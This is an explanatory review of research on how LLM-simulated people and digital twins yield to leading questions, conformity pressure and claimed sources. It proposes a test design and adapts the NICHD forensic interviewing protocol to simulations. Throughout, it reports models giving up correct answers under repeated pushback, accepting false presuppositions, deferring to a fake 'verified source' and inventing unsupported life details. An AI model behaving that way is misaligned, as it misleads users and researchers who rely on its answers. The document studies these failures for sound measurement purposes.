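Shah and colleagues invented their characters, so nobody could say how much the characters should have agreed. With digital twins, researchers can compare the twin's deference with the real person's. In one of the 19 studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether twins follow a survey's instructions more obediently than people do. They ran three tasks with 1,001 people and their twins. Each twin had the usual record of more than 500 survey answers.

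In the first task, people and their twins rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote one argument for the other side that they found compelling, and rated their support again. People moved 6.2 points towards the other side on average and twins moved 2.8, although obedient twins should have moved further than their humans. The human survey named the side to argue for, while the twins were told only to take a position different from their own. Peng and colleagues accept that this slight difference in instructions could explain the result.

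In the second task, participants imagined everyday situations in either a plain version or one meant to provoke a reaction. For example, some imagined working on a team project, and others a team project where a teammate had missed a deadline. Across three situations, the provoking version moved people's ratings by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale and twins' ratings by 0.43. People reacted more than twins did to the missed deadline and to solving a puzzle under pressure, but twins reacted more to a sudden pain in the foot while lying in bed.

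The third task was deliberately absurd. Participants imagined being an echo that comes before its sound or one that comes during it, hearing smells or smelling sounds, and being one of two impossible mirrors. They rated, for instance, how content they were with their existence. Peng and colleagues wondered whether twins would respond to differences that people would ignore. For the echoes and the smells, the version affected twins' and people's ratings about equally, though in opposite directions. For the mirrors, it affected people's ratings more, with a difference of 0.88 points compared with 0.56 for twins.

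The results of the three tasks count against the idea that twins are generally more obedient than people, but they don't show how twins would respond to a leading question. The tasks instructed twins to imagine something, which is different from getting them to accept a false claim about themselves. The questions didn't indicate a preferred answer or presuppose an event that hadn't happened.

### Twins that see what others think

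Twins do seem to yield more than people do when they see others' opinions. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) built twins of 341 participants from an earlier experiment, using only their demographic details and scores on five personality traits. Each participant had rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen what several others thought, and then had a chance to change their rating. Twelve open-weight models each simulated all 341 people, following the same steps and seeing the same responses from others.

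If *x*₁ is someone's first rating, *x*₂ the second and *p* the average rating of the people they saw, then

social influence = correlation between (*p* − *x*₁) and (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

A high value means that people move towards the group, and move further when they started further away. The value was about 0.32 for the humans and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B. The difference from the humans was statistically significant for eight of those 11. The twelfth model, Qwen3 4B, showed no influence.

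The measure has a weakness because *x*₁ is subtracted in both brackets. Suppose a twin would normally answer 2, gives a 4 by chance, and returns to 2 the second time. Both brackets are two points lower than they should be, and the twin seems to have followed the group when it only returned to its usual answer. This affects humans too, but Proma and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their answers more random. The prompt did remind each twin of its first rating and the reason it gave, which should have kept its second rating closer to the first. But it also told the twin to consider the other opinions and explain its update, whereas the humans could keep their first rating.

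These twins were probably more conformist than their humans, though the true gap may be smaller than the measured one. Peng and colleagues' twins had far richer records and shifted less than their humans did, so a fuller record could make a twin less easily swayed. But their twins also had to think of the opposing argument themselves. Either difference could explain the smaller shift until someone tests both kinds of record on the same task.

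### Pressure over several turns

A user can keep pressing a model after its first answer. SYCON, a test by Hong and colleagues, applies pressure over five turns and measures how many turns the model lasts before it gives way. In the debate part, the model defends an assigned argument while the user disagrees four times in the same words, without giving reasons. Another part starts with questions from the CREPE dataset that contain false presuppositions. The user first expresses uncertainty, then repeats the false claim more confidently, then offers a personal anecdote, and finally expresses disbelief.

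| Model | Turns held, debate | Turns held, false presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.90 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 3.21 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.98 |

The larger models and the reasoning models barely changed their positions in a debate, but none of the 17 models held out against a false presupposition for more than 3.21 turns on average. All of them date from early 2025 or before, so current models may well do better. In the debate, the position to defend is clear from the start, whereas a model has to detect a false presupposition before it can resist it.

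The averages in the second column don't show that resistance wears down gradually. A model would average 3.0 turns if it missed 40% of the false presuppositions from the start and never gave way on the rest, but also if it always held out for exactly three turns. The first model would need to get better at noticing false presuppositions, and the second at resisting repeated pressure.

Hong and colleagues also compared several models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After one expression of disagreement in a debate, Llama 3.1 8B kept its position 94% of the time before this training and 45% after it. The drop is consistent with the training teaching deference. But the largest Qwen model became steadier after training, and models without assistant training tend to repeat themselves, which looks like firmness. Training made no consistent difference to whether models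 accepted false presuppositions, so deference to the user is unlikely to be the main reason they accept them.

One SYCON prompt resembles a persona because it has the model reason as someone called "Andrew". With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B held its side of a debate for 4.56 turns, compared with 2.81 when the prompt addressed it as "you". On false presuppositions, changing "you" to "Andrew" took it from 1.59 turns to 1.46, and across the models the name made no clear difference. Andrew has no biography, so he is far from a simulated person, but the debate result fits the pattern in Shah and colleagues' results, where having a persona helped models hold an opinion.

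Newer work on sustained pressure often gives the persona to the user rather than the model. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reuses the SYCON debates and gives the model a description of the person it is arguing with. *SPINE* (2026) scripts a user who is confidently mistaken, never concedes and must find a new argument every turn, choosing from 23 kinds of fallacy and plain pushback. This is a good imitation of a user with a theory about the nurse. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) gives the model an identity, such as a religious conservative, and sets it against a user from another camp, but the dispute is again about opinions rather than events in the character's life.

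A long conversation doesn't by itself make a model drift out of character. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters through long stories. Scores for the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically didn't decline. Without a written persona, the characters drifted. However, nobody in these stories was trying to talk the characters into anything, and a model playing a nurse could stay perfectly in character while accepting a questioner's suggestions that she has a husband, is burned out and has quarreled with her manager.

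### "Your file says you were burnt out"

When a user cites a source, models may defer to it even if they would resist the user alone. Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, using general knowledge questions and no simulated person. One note attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source", and in another the user claimed to be an expert who was pretty sure of it. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note citing a source overturned 45–88% of the answers that had been correct. In most of the models, it overturned more correct answers than the user's claim did. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave way to neither note.

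Kumar and Chopra then found a pattern of internal activity associated with each kind of deference in the open-weight models. They removed one pattern at a time and counted how often the model still accepted the wrong answer. In Qwen3.5, removing the pattern for sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the pattern for users cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and agreement with a wrong user by 42. In two other models, removing each pattern also mainly reduced the kind of deference associated with it. Training a model to defer less to its users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to sources.

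A user who tells the nurse, "Your exit interview says you left because of burnout," applies both kinds of pressure at once. If her profile contains no exit interview, the claim has no more support than the original question did, but it looks like evidence. The task is also harder than the quiz, where the model usually knew the right answer before it saw the note.

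## Measuring whether a simulated person is being led

If the simulated nurse says she was burnt out, the question may have led her, but she might also say "yes" to almost anything, or the model might attribute burnout to every nurse who leaves early, whatever the wording. One answer can't separate these causes, so a tester has to put the same claim to her in several wordings and compare the replies.

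No published study seems to have done all of this with a simulated person. The test below is a synthesis of existing methods from survey research, forensic psychology and work on sycophancy:

1. Choose claims that the record supports, claims that it contradicts and claims that it leaves unspecified, say 20 of each.
2. Turn each claim into four questions that differ only in wording.
3. Ask each question in a fresh copy of the same conversation.
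4. Score whether each reply affirms the claim, denies it or abstains, and separately whether it invents any detail.
5. Challenge the answer once, without adding information, and record whether it changes.
6. Put the same questions to real people, ideally the person simulated.

For the nurse's burnout, which her profile leaves unspecified, the four questions might be:

| Form | Question |
|---|---|
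| Open | "Why did you leave your job in 2019?" |
| Balanced choice | "When you left, were you burnt out, or were you not?" |
| Leading towards | "You were burnt out when you left, weren't you?" |
| Leading away | "You weren't burnt out when you left, were you?" |

If she mentions burnout in reply to the open question, it probably comes from the model's picture of nurses rather than the tester's wording. The balanced question is the baseline for the two leading ones. To test presuppositions, a tester can add a fifth form, such as "How did the burnout affect you?", and count any reply that accepts there was burnout as an affirmation.

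Kumar and Chopra used a similar design, asking each quiz question with no note, with a note endorsing the right answer, and with the same note endorsing the wrong answer. They counted a change only where the model had answered correctly without a note, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for deference. In all five open-weight models, a note with a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and one citing a "verified source" changed the most. A tester should therefore use equally forceful questions for every claim. Otherwise, the simulation will seem least sure of the claims tested with the most forceful questions.

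Each question needs a fresh copy of the conversation, as Vetticaden and colleagues did with their witnesses. Otherwise, if the nurse accepts in one answer that she burnt out, that answer is still in the conversation when she is asked about her sleep. Even harmless earlier questions can affect later answers. Kim and colleagues asked simulated people the same basic questions, such as their year of birth, in separate sessions. They then repeated this with the questions shuffled and the randomness in the models' word choice switched off. Two of the seven groups they tested this way matched their earlier answers less often than before.

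### Scoring the replies

Invented detail needs its own score because it can accompany any of the three kinds of answer. For example, the nurse might deny the burnout but blame night shifts instead. Designers disagree about which inventions matter. The simulated patient in *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors in online consultations, normally treats missing information as unknown. It may add a small detail that a patient could plausibly perceive, but only where "I don't know" would be clearly implausible, and it may never invent test results. A tester has to decide which inventions to allow before seeing any replies.

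Simulated patients' answers need scoring even when the instructions tell them not to guess. *MoBayes* (2026), which tests a clinical decision support system, instructs its simulated patients to express uncertainty about anything their profiles don't list, but the models still occasionally inferred plausible answers that the profile didn't support. The example interviews in *DIPSY* make such answers easier to catch because they link each reply to the profile item that the patient drew on. A scorer can compare the reply with that item instead of searching the whole profile.

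The challenge in step 5 can be as simple as "Are you sure?" But some answers would change even without a challenge, so for each reply the tester needs two more copies of the conversation, one to challenge the answer and one to only repeat the question. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), in which simulated patients push back against an AI doctor's diagnosis, also includes a control condition, and it doesn't count a doctor as adopting the patient's belief if the diagnosis already matched it. Unlike the Gudjonsson scale, a test of faithfulness should also record the direction of each change, since a nurse who moves from "yes" to "I haven't said" has improved.

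*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) argues for reporting a profile of separate tendencies rather than a single score, because the same wrong answer can come from poor calibration, weak tracking of sources or pressure to be helpful. That seems right for these counts too, since a simulation that gives way to leading questions needs a different fix from one that invents symptoms however the question is worded.

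### A worked example

Suppose the tester puts 20 unspecified claims to the nurse and gets these invented results:

| Wording | Affirms | Denies | Abstains | Replies with invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced choice | 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Leading towards | 9 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Leading away | 1 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The leading effect is the share of claims she affirms under the leading-towards wording minus the share she affirms under the balanced wording:

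9/20 − 2/20 = 45% − 10% = 35 percentage points

Suppose the real nurse answers the same questions and her leading effect is 10 points. The simulation's excess is then 35 − 10 = 25 points. Leading questions shift its answers more than hers, at least on these claims.

Twenty claims is a small sample, though, so these rates are imprecise. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a count. Using the Wilson method, which Kumar and Chopra also use for their rates, the interval is about 26% to 66% for 9 out of 20 and about 3% to 30% for 2 out of 20. If we treat the two counts as independent, the leading effect of 35 points has a 95% interval from about 7 to 57 points.

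The counts aren't independent, because the tester put the same 20 claims in both wordings, and it helps to know which claims changed. Suppose the two claims the nurse affirmed under the balanced wording are among the nine she affirmed under the leading one. Then seven answers moved towards "yes" and none moved back. If moves in either direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the two are not among the nine, nine answers moved towards "yes" and two moved back, and the chance rises to between 6% and 7%. The totals are the same in both cases, so a tester should publish the results claim by claim.

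The excess over the real person is even less certain, because her answers are a small sample too. If she affirmed 4 of the 20 claims under the balanced wording and 6 under the leading one, the interval for the excess would run from about −12 to +60 points, which includes zero. A good chance of detecting an excess of 25 points would require around 90 claims. Asking the same 20 questions a hundred times doesn't solve this, because it shows more precisely how the model answers those questions but not how it would answer others.

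Under the leading-towards wording, the nurse did not say "yes" to 11 claims. If 4 of those answers change to "yes" after the challenge "Are you sure?" and only 1 does after a plain repetition, then about 3 of the 11 answers changed because of the challenge.

### What goes wrong without the controls

Without leading-away questions, a bias towards the word "yes" looks like suggestibility. Suppose a simulation affirms 9 claims when the tester says "You were burnt out, weren't you?" and also affirms 9 when the tester says "You weren't burnt out, were you?" The tester suggested opposite answers, so the simulation isn't following the tester. The nurse in the table does follow suggestions, in both directions. Under the leading-away wording she affirmed 1 claim and denied 12, twice as many denials as under the balanced wording. Reverse-keyed items separate trait from bias in the same way. The test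 only works if the replies are full sentences, since a bare "yes" to "You weren't burnt out, were you?" could mean either that the person was burnt out or that they weren't.

If the test includes no supported claims, a simulation that denies everything gets a perfect result. It affirms none of the unspecified claims under any wording, so its leading effect is zero, the same as that of a simulation that always abstains correctly. Asking about a supported claim, such as whether the person left her job in 2019, distinguishes the two, because the first simulation denies that too. Contradicted claims test whether a leading question can override what the record states, which is a worse failure than filling a gap.

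Without a human baseline, nobody can say whether 35 points is unrealistic. Getting one is difficult because the real nurse knows whether she burnt out. She also knows whether other claims left unspecified in her profile are true, so her "yes" may simply be correct. The baseline therefore has to be her leading effect rather than the number of claims she affirms. The facts about her are the same under both wordings, so subtracting one result from the other removes their influence.

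A tester also can't return a person to the start of the conversation. Once she has heard "You were burnt out, weren't you?", she may answer the balanced question differently. The tester can ask the two versions several weeks apart, or ask them of separate groups, as Loftus did with the barn. Separate groups give a cleaner comparison, but the baseline then describes people like the nurse rather than the nurse herself.

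The people should also answer under the same conditions as the simulation. *The Average Patient* lists as a limitation that its human samples differed from its simulated patients in population, language and how they filled in the questionnaires. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) avoids the mismatch in people by comparing each simulation with the person it simulates. In that study, 46 adults each took a one-hour interview with an AI and then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. Adaptive follow-up questions helped the simulations recover people's personalities more accurately but did not improve predictions of their decisions. So a simulation that matches its person on a personality test may still give in to leading questions at a very different rate.

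### Two audits of the same survey

A scoring mistake can make a small bias look much larger. The first version of *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026), an audit of simulated Lithuanian employees, reported that the simulated employees acquiesced more than the real ones by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. For GPT-5.4 mini, which ranked first in the audit, the difference was +1.29. In October, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) corrected the GPT-5.4 mini figure to +0.21.

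Two mistakes had combined. One was the index, which subtracted a respondent's average on reverse-keyed items from their average on forward-keyed ones. On a five-point scale, someone who follows the content of the statements might average 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items, for a score of 2, while someone who agrees with everything might average 4 on both and score 0. So the index measured how well people followed the content, which is nearly the opposite of acquiescence.

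The other mistake was that the file of human answers stored reverse-keyed items already flipped, so that a high number always meant a positive attitude, while the file of model answers stored them as given. The person who averaged 4 and 2 was therefore recorded as 4 and 4 and scored 0 on the index, while a simulated employee with identical answers was recorded as 4 and 2 and scored 2. On the statement "I usually resist new ideas", the real employees averaged 1.86 and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.97, but the original scoring compared the model's 1.97 with a flipped human average of 4.14. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė deliberately repeated both mistakes, they got +1.28, almost exactly the published figure.

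The corrections also moved GPT-5.4 mini from first place to tenth. A separate bug had lowered the score of a purely statistical model that imitates patterns in the human answers. Fixing it raised that score from 0.69 to 0.93, above every language model, although the statistical model had the advantage of being fitted to the same people it was scored against. Together, the fixes strengthened the audit's main conclusion, that simulated employees can't replace real ones, but mostly eliminated its finding about acquiescence. The average shift across models is now the modest 0.24 of a standard deviation given earlier.

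Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking the scoring on one item whose answer is known, which would have caught the flipped data. The same check is useful in a test of leading questions, where a tester can easily mistake a "no" to a leading-away question for resistance. The tester can ask about the supported 2019 claim in all four wordings and confirm that the scoring sheet marks the correct answer as correct each time.

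Even the corrected index can mislead, because a model that misreads reverse-keyed statements can score as if it habitually agreed. *Probable but Not Valid* also tests 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, scored +2.68 standard deviations on acquiescence, apparently because it misread reversed statements. It agreed slightly less than people did with forward-keyed statements (−0.85) but far more with reverse-keyed ones (+6.20), a difference visible only when the two figures are reported separately. It gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86, more or less as if the statement said the opposite.

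In the second audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also measured how closely each simulated sample resembled 100 real employees, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Other groups of 100 real employees from the same survey averaged 0.79, while the best language model reached 0.84 and eight models scored above the average human group. With 100 people, the score is too noisy to rank the best models against real respondents. A tester without a second human group would not have noticed this.

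### Interrogating a simulated person

Kim and colleagues' PICON, which compared Character.ai's public figures with ordinary people, is the most thorough published interrogation of simulated people. Its method comes from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked suspects linked questions about the details of their lives, confronted them with outside facts, and had them repeat their story.

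PICON's session has 50 questions. The first ten cover basics such as age, work and family, and the other 40 follow up on what the simulated person has said. When a reply names something searchable, such as a university course, a program looks it up on the web and asks the simulated person to confirm that it has found the right one. At the end, the interviewer asks the ten basic questions again. The test produces three scores:

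- Internal consistency combines the share of replies that are substantive with the share that don't contradict earlier replies.
- External consistency combines the share of turns that contain checkable claims with the share of confirmed claims that the web evidence doesn't refute.
- Retest consistency is the share of the ten basic questions that get the same answer twice.

Kim and colleagues tested eight groups of ten simulated people each. Besides Character.ai, these included digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, two systems that give a general-purpose model the details of an invented person (Nemotron and Human Simulacra), and two models specially trained to play characters (Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter). The 63 human participants took the same kind of interview by typing in a chat window.

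| Group | Substantive replies | Free of contradiction | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
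| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group matched the real people on all three scores. Some failures were obvious, such as a simulated person whose year of birth changed from 1999 to 1944. Others only appeared when Kim and colleagues compared several replies. One simulated person named a spouse, later said that the spouse had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. Any two of those statements could be true, but not all three. Perfection is the wrong standard, though, since real people lost marks in the retest for replies like "I already answered that".

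Kim and colleagues recruited the participants, mostly Koreans in their twenties to forties, through personal networks. None of them was a person simulated in the test, so their answers show roughly how consistent people are in such an interview, but not how consistent the person behind a particular twin would be.

Character.ai makes many false claims, but its external score is higher than the real people's because the formula also gives credit for making more checkable claims. A simulation can therefore score higher than truthful people by inventing more checkable claims.

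The confirmation questions are also leading. In Kim and colleagues' example, a simulated professor mentions a course code, the interviewer asks whether it is the computer security course at Berkeley, and the professor says yes. A simulated person who agrees too readily would confirm whatever the search turned up. Real people rejected 18% of the claims they were asked to confirm, while five of the eight simulated groups rejected between 7% and 14%. The simulated people might have been acquiescing, or the searches might have found better matches for them. PICON has no version of these questions that leads away from the claim, which could settle which explanation is right.

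### Why consistency doesn't show faithfulness

PICON tests simulated people without access to their profiles, so it can cover commercial services that keep those profiles secret. However, it can only compare the replies with one another and with information on the web. The web checks don't cover the speaker's own life, so the test would not catch a simulated nurse who consistently described the same invented husband.

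A faithful simulation can also score badly on PICON. The Twin-2K-500 twins contradicted themselves in only 2% of turns, fewer than real people did, but they gave substantive replies to just 38% of the questions. Kim and colleagues describe the twins' replies as evasive or irrelevant, and some surely were. But the researchers built the twins from survey answers, which are unlikely to include an employer's name or a wedding date, so part of the low score probably comes from PICON's penalty for abstaining.

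Kim and colleagues also ran sessions that stayed on one topic, such as education. As the questions got more specific, the simulated people from Character.ai and Human Simulacra kept answering but contradicted themselves more. Kim and colleagues conclude that the simulated people were making up details that weren't in their profiles. Only one simulated person from each group took part, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that contradictions can reveal made-up details, though a lack of contradictions doesn't rule them out.

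### Can a model do the scoring?

Scoring thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so most researchers use another language model as the judge. To choose theirs, Kim and colleagues had five people and 13 candidate models label the same 200 turns from four interviews. The people agreed with one another at 0.885 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them at 0.829, and the worst at 0.481. Newer models weren't reliably better, and Gemini 3 Flash reached only 0.681. The 0.829 is probably slightly too high, because Kim and colleagues used the same small sample to pick the best of the 13 models and to report its score.

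A judge also can't score a claim that nobody has extracted from the reply. The model that extracted claims for PICON found 73% of those marked by human annotators. It did better in a later check, in which people corrected its list instead of writing their own, but correcting a list makes it easier to overlook what is missing. Extraction matters even more for replies like "Around the spring of 2018", which accept that the burnout happened without mentioning it.

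Overall agreement can also hide the most damaging errors. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real affirmations and mistakes 10% of other replies for affirmations. In the worked example, the measured affirmation rate would be 46% instead of 45% under the leading wording, and 18% instead of 10% under the balanced wording. The leading effect would shrink from 35 points to 28 but would still be evident.

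The problem is much worse if the judge makes more mistakes under one wording than under the other. A judge that reads "You were burnt out, weren't you?" just before a vague reply may be more likely to mistake the reply for agreement. Suppose it mistakes 30% of non-affirming replies for affirmations under the leading wording, but still only 10% under the balanced wording. If a simulation affirms 10% of claims under both wordings, the judge would report 18% under the balanced wording and 36% under the leading one, a false effect of 18 percentage points.

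A tester should therefore compare the judge's judgments with people's separately for each wording. A second judge also helps, although two models can make the same mistakes. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* used a model from a different family to repeat its labeling. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of AI general practitioners, two senior physicians read 32 conversations alongside the original patient records and judged the simulated patient's factual consistency turn by turn. This is slow, but it checks the replies against the record, which agreement between two models doesn't do.

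Hiding the question from the judge would prevent it from influencing the judgment, but the judge couldn't interpret a bare "yes" without it. To address this, one model could rewrite each reply as a complete statement, such as "I was burnt out when I left", and a second model that never sees the question could compare that statement with the record. The first model still sees the leading question and can read too much into a vague reply, so people would need to check its rewrites.

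## Asking neutral questions

Someone who finds that leading questions sway the simulated nurse can change the simulation or the questions. Most users can't alter the model or its prompt, so rewording the questions is often their only option. People who interview children about suspected abuse have worked on the same problem for decades, because a child's account may be the only evidence and a careless question can spoil it.

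### The NICHD protocol

The interview protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) is one of the most thoroughly tested methods for asking neutral questions. In *A structured interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness of investigative interviews*, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) explain how to turn research on children's memory and communication into guidelines for interviewers. The protocol gives interviewers a structure and model wording because advice alone does little to change how they ask questions. Interviewers who know that open questions are better still rely too much on closed ones, as Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*.

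*Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* divides the protocol into ten phases. In outline, the interviewer:

1. introduces themselves and explains the purpose of the interview;
2. teaches the ground rules, which include telling the truth, saying "I don't know" instead of guessing, and correcting the interviewer's mistakes;
3. builds rapport;
4. has the child practise by describing a harmless recent event in reply to open prompts;
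5. turns to the matter under investigation and invites the child to tell everything that happened;
6. asks focused questions about anything important that is still missing, and follows the answers with more open prompts;
7. asks about earlier disclosures, closes the interview and ends on a neutral topic.

A revised version puts rapport before the ground rules and has the interviewer offer support throughout.

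Sun and colleagues rank the questions themselves from most to least recommended. The examples here adapt their ranking to the nurse.

| Type | What the interviewer does | Question to the simulated nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Leaves the content to the interviewee | "Tell me about leaving your job." |
| Cued invitation | Asks for more about something the interviewee mentioned | "You said you left in 2019. Tell me more about that." |
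| Directive | Asks who, what, when or where about something already mentioned | "What month did you leave?" |
| Option-posing | Offers a yes/no or a fixed choice | "Were you burnt out?" |
| Suggestive | Adds new information or implies the answer | "You were burnt out, weren't you?" |

With questions further down the table, more of the content comes from the interviewer. "Were you burnt out?" can be answered either way, but it still introduces the idea of burnout, so the interviewer saves such questions for essential details that open prompts haven't produced.

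### What the protocol changes

*Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol* (Tamm, Otzipka and Volbert, 2021) summarises research finding that interviewers who follow the protocol ask better questions and get more and better information than interviewers with no protocol. Regular feedback also helps. Stolzenberg studied forensic interviewers who reviewed their own and each other's interviews for ten weeks. The proportion of option-posing questions fell by 31% and the proportion of open invitations rose by 47%. Sun and colleagues warn that such gains can disappear quickly when the feedback stops.

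*Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices* (Erens, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 35% of the Dutch child-protection workers surveyed agreed that interviewers should exhaust open questions before asking directive ones.

Children say more in reply to open prompts. Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013), in *The NICHD investigative interview protocol*, interviewed 128 children aged five to seven about an event staged four to six weeks earlier. Open invitations drew more detailed answers than directive prompts, and the answers were no less accurate. NCAC's *Question Types in Forensic Interviews of Children* (2025), a bibliography, describes a study of real interviews in which nearly 70% of general invitations and 83% of cued ones produced relevant information, but the interviewers usually tried only one invitation before moving on to other kinds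 of question.

Accuracy is harder to establish in real cases because nobody knows exactly what happened, so the studies Berg (2019) reviewed used substitutes for the truth. Four scored children's statements with a checklist of features thought typical of true accounts. All four found higher scores with open questions, though one found this only for older children. A fifth study found fewer self-contradictions with open questions. Two others used confirmed cases and confessions, arguably the best substitute, and only one found that open questions drew more accurate information.

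### Practising "I don't know"

Ground rules are the part of the protocol that most resembles an instruction to a language model, but the evidence that they help children is mixed. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019) taught 99 children, 44 of whom had an intellectual disability, to tell the truth, say "I don't know" and correct the interviewer. Each child practised every rule once, or twice if the first attempt failed, and 56% got all three right first time. The interviewer then asked about a first-aid session at school the week before, and finished with 16 suggestive questions.

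During the main interview, children said "I don't know", "I can't remember" or something similar 10.4 times on average, but corrected the interviewer only 1.2 times. When the questions became suggestive, they made 5.1 corrections on average. About 85% of what they said in the main interview was correct, compared with 59% of their answers to the suggestive questions. Children who corrected the interviewer more often during the suggestive questions answered more of them accurately.

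Every child learned the rules, so this study can't show whether the teaching helped. Brown, Lewis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared children who practised the rules with children who only heard them. Practice made children say "I don't know" more often, but it didn't make them more accurate or more likely to correct the interviewer.

In the 2019 study, success with one rule was also unrelated to success with the others. This matters for the nurse because the burnout question calls for a correction. If she replies, "I don't know how it affected them," she admits ignorance but still accepts that she burnt out and has a family.

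### Survey wording

Survey researchers need answers they can count, so they can't rely on open invitations alone. They have three main remedies for acquiescence. Suppose a questionnaire asks the nurse whether she agrees with the statement "My work was rewarding."

An item-specific question replaces the agreement scale with answers about the subject itself, as in "How rewarding was your work: not at all, slightly, moderately, very or extremely?" The nurse can no longer say "agree" out of habit, but she can still favour the middle of the scale. In the study of simulated Lithuanian employees, that tendency was much stronger than acquiescence.

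A balanced question states both sides, as in "Was your work rewarding or unrewarding?" In the General Social Survey experiment on men and politics, fewer people favoured men when the question was balanced. Balance removes the one-sided suggestion but still limits people to the researcher's options. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, warn that fixed answer options can introduce ideas that people didn't already have in mind. For example, "Were you burnt out, or were you not?" is balanced but still introduces the idea of burnout.

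Reverse-keyed items let the researcher estimate the bias across many answers and subtract it, but each answer remains as biased as it was. They therefore help with a trait score but not with a single fact about the nurse's life. They also fail if the model misreads the reversed statements, as one of the "decision models" in the Lithuanian audit apparently did.

All three remedies can leave a false presupposition in the question. "How much did your burnout affect your family: not at all, slightly or a great deal?" is item-specific, but even someone who answers "not at all" accepts that they had burnout. A survey of simulated people also needs to offer an answer such as "I haven't said", or the model will have to choose an option when the record supports none of them.

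### Three questions rewritten

To make a question neutral, the user can list everything it suggests or takes for granted, cross out whatever the record doesn't support, and ask about what remains.

| Leading question | What the record supports | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| To the nurse: "How did the burnout that made you quit affect your family?" | She left her job in 2019 | "Tell me about leaving your job in 2019." |
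| To a patient: "Your headaches are worst in the mornings, aren't they?" | She has intermittent headaches | "Tell me about your headaches." |
| To Beethoven: "Do you remember your friend Karl Amenda, who taught you the violin?" | Somebody taught him the violin | "Who taught you the violin?" |

The question to Beethoven still presupposes that he had a violin teacher, but this is harmless because he did. If the user wants to know about the nurse's family, that needs a separate question, preferably asked after she has had a chance to mention a family herself.

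Neutral wording removes the user's suggestion, but the model can still invent an answer. If asked about leaving her job, the nurse might reply, "I'd been running on empty for years." Her profile supports this answer no better than it did when the user suggested burnout. *The Average Patient* used neutral interview questions, yet patients defined only by the severity of their depression still appeared to have nearly every symptom.

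Open questions may even produce more invented details, because they invite longer answers. The simulated witnesses built by Vetticaden and colleagues gave much longer answers to open questions than to leading ones, partly because they were designed to. A child's long answers are valuable because the child may remember more than the first reply contained. But the model playing the nurse has only her profile, so once it has said that she left in 2019, it must respond to "Tell me more" by either abstaining or making something up.

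A user should therefore probably stop asking for more detail much sooner than a forensic interviewer would. Directive questions, such as "What year did you leave?", are also less of a concern when the profile contains the answer.

Cued invitations need more care with a simulated person than with a child. If the model has made up a husband for the nurse, "You mentioned your husband. Tell me more about him" follows the protocol, since it uses her own words, but it builds on a false detail. The user has to check a detail against the record as well as the conversation before following it up.

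The studies described so far make it hard to say how much rewording helps. Vetticaden and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They put open and leading questions to identical copies of the same witness, but they didn't score the open answers for unsupported claims. The models in *Framing QA* were somewhat more accurate on neutral questions than on misleading ones, but they weren't simulating anyone, and every question had a correct answer. Rewording the burnout question keeps the user from suggesting burnout but doesn't guarantee a faithful reply.

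### Rules and audits for interviewers

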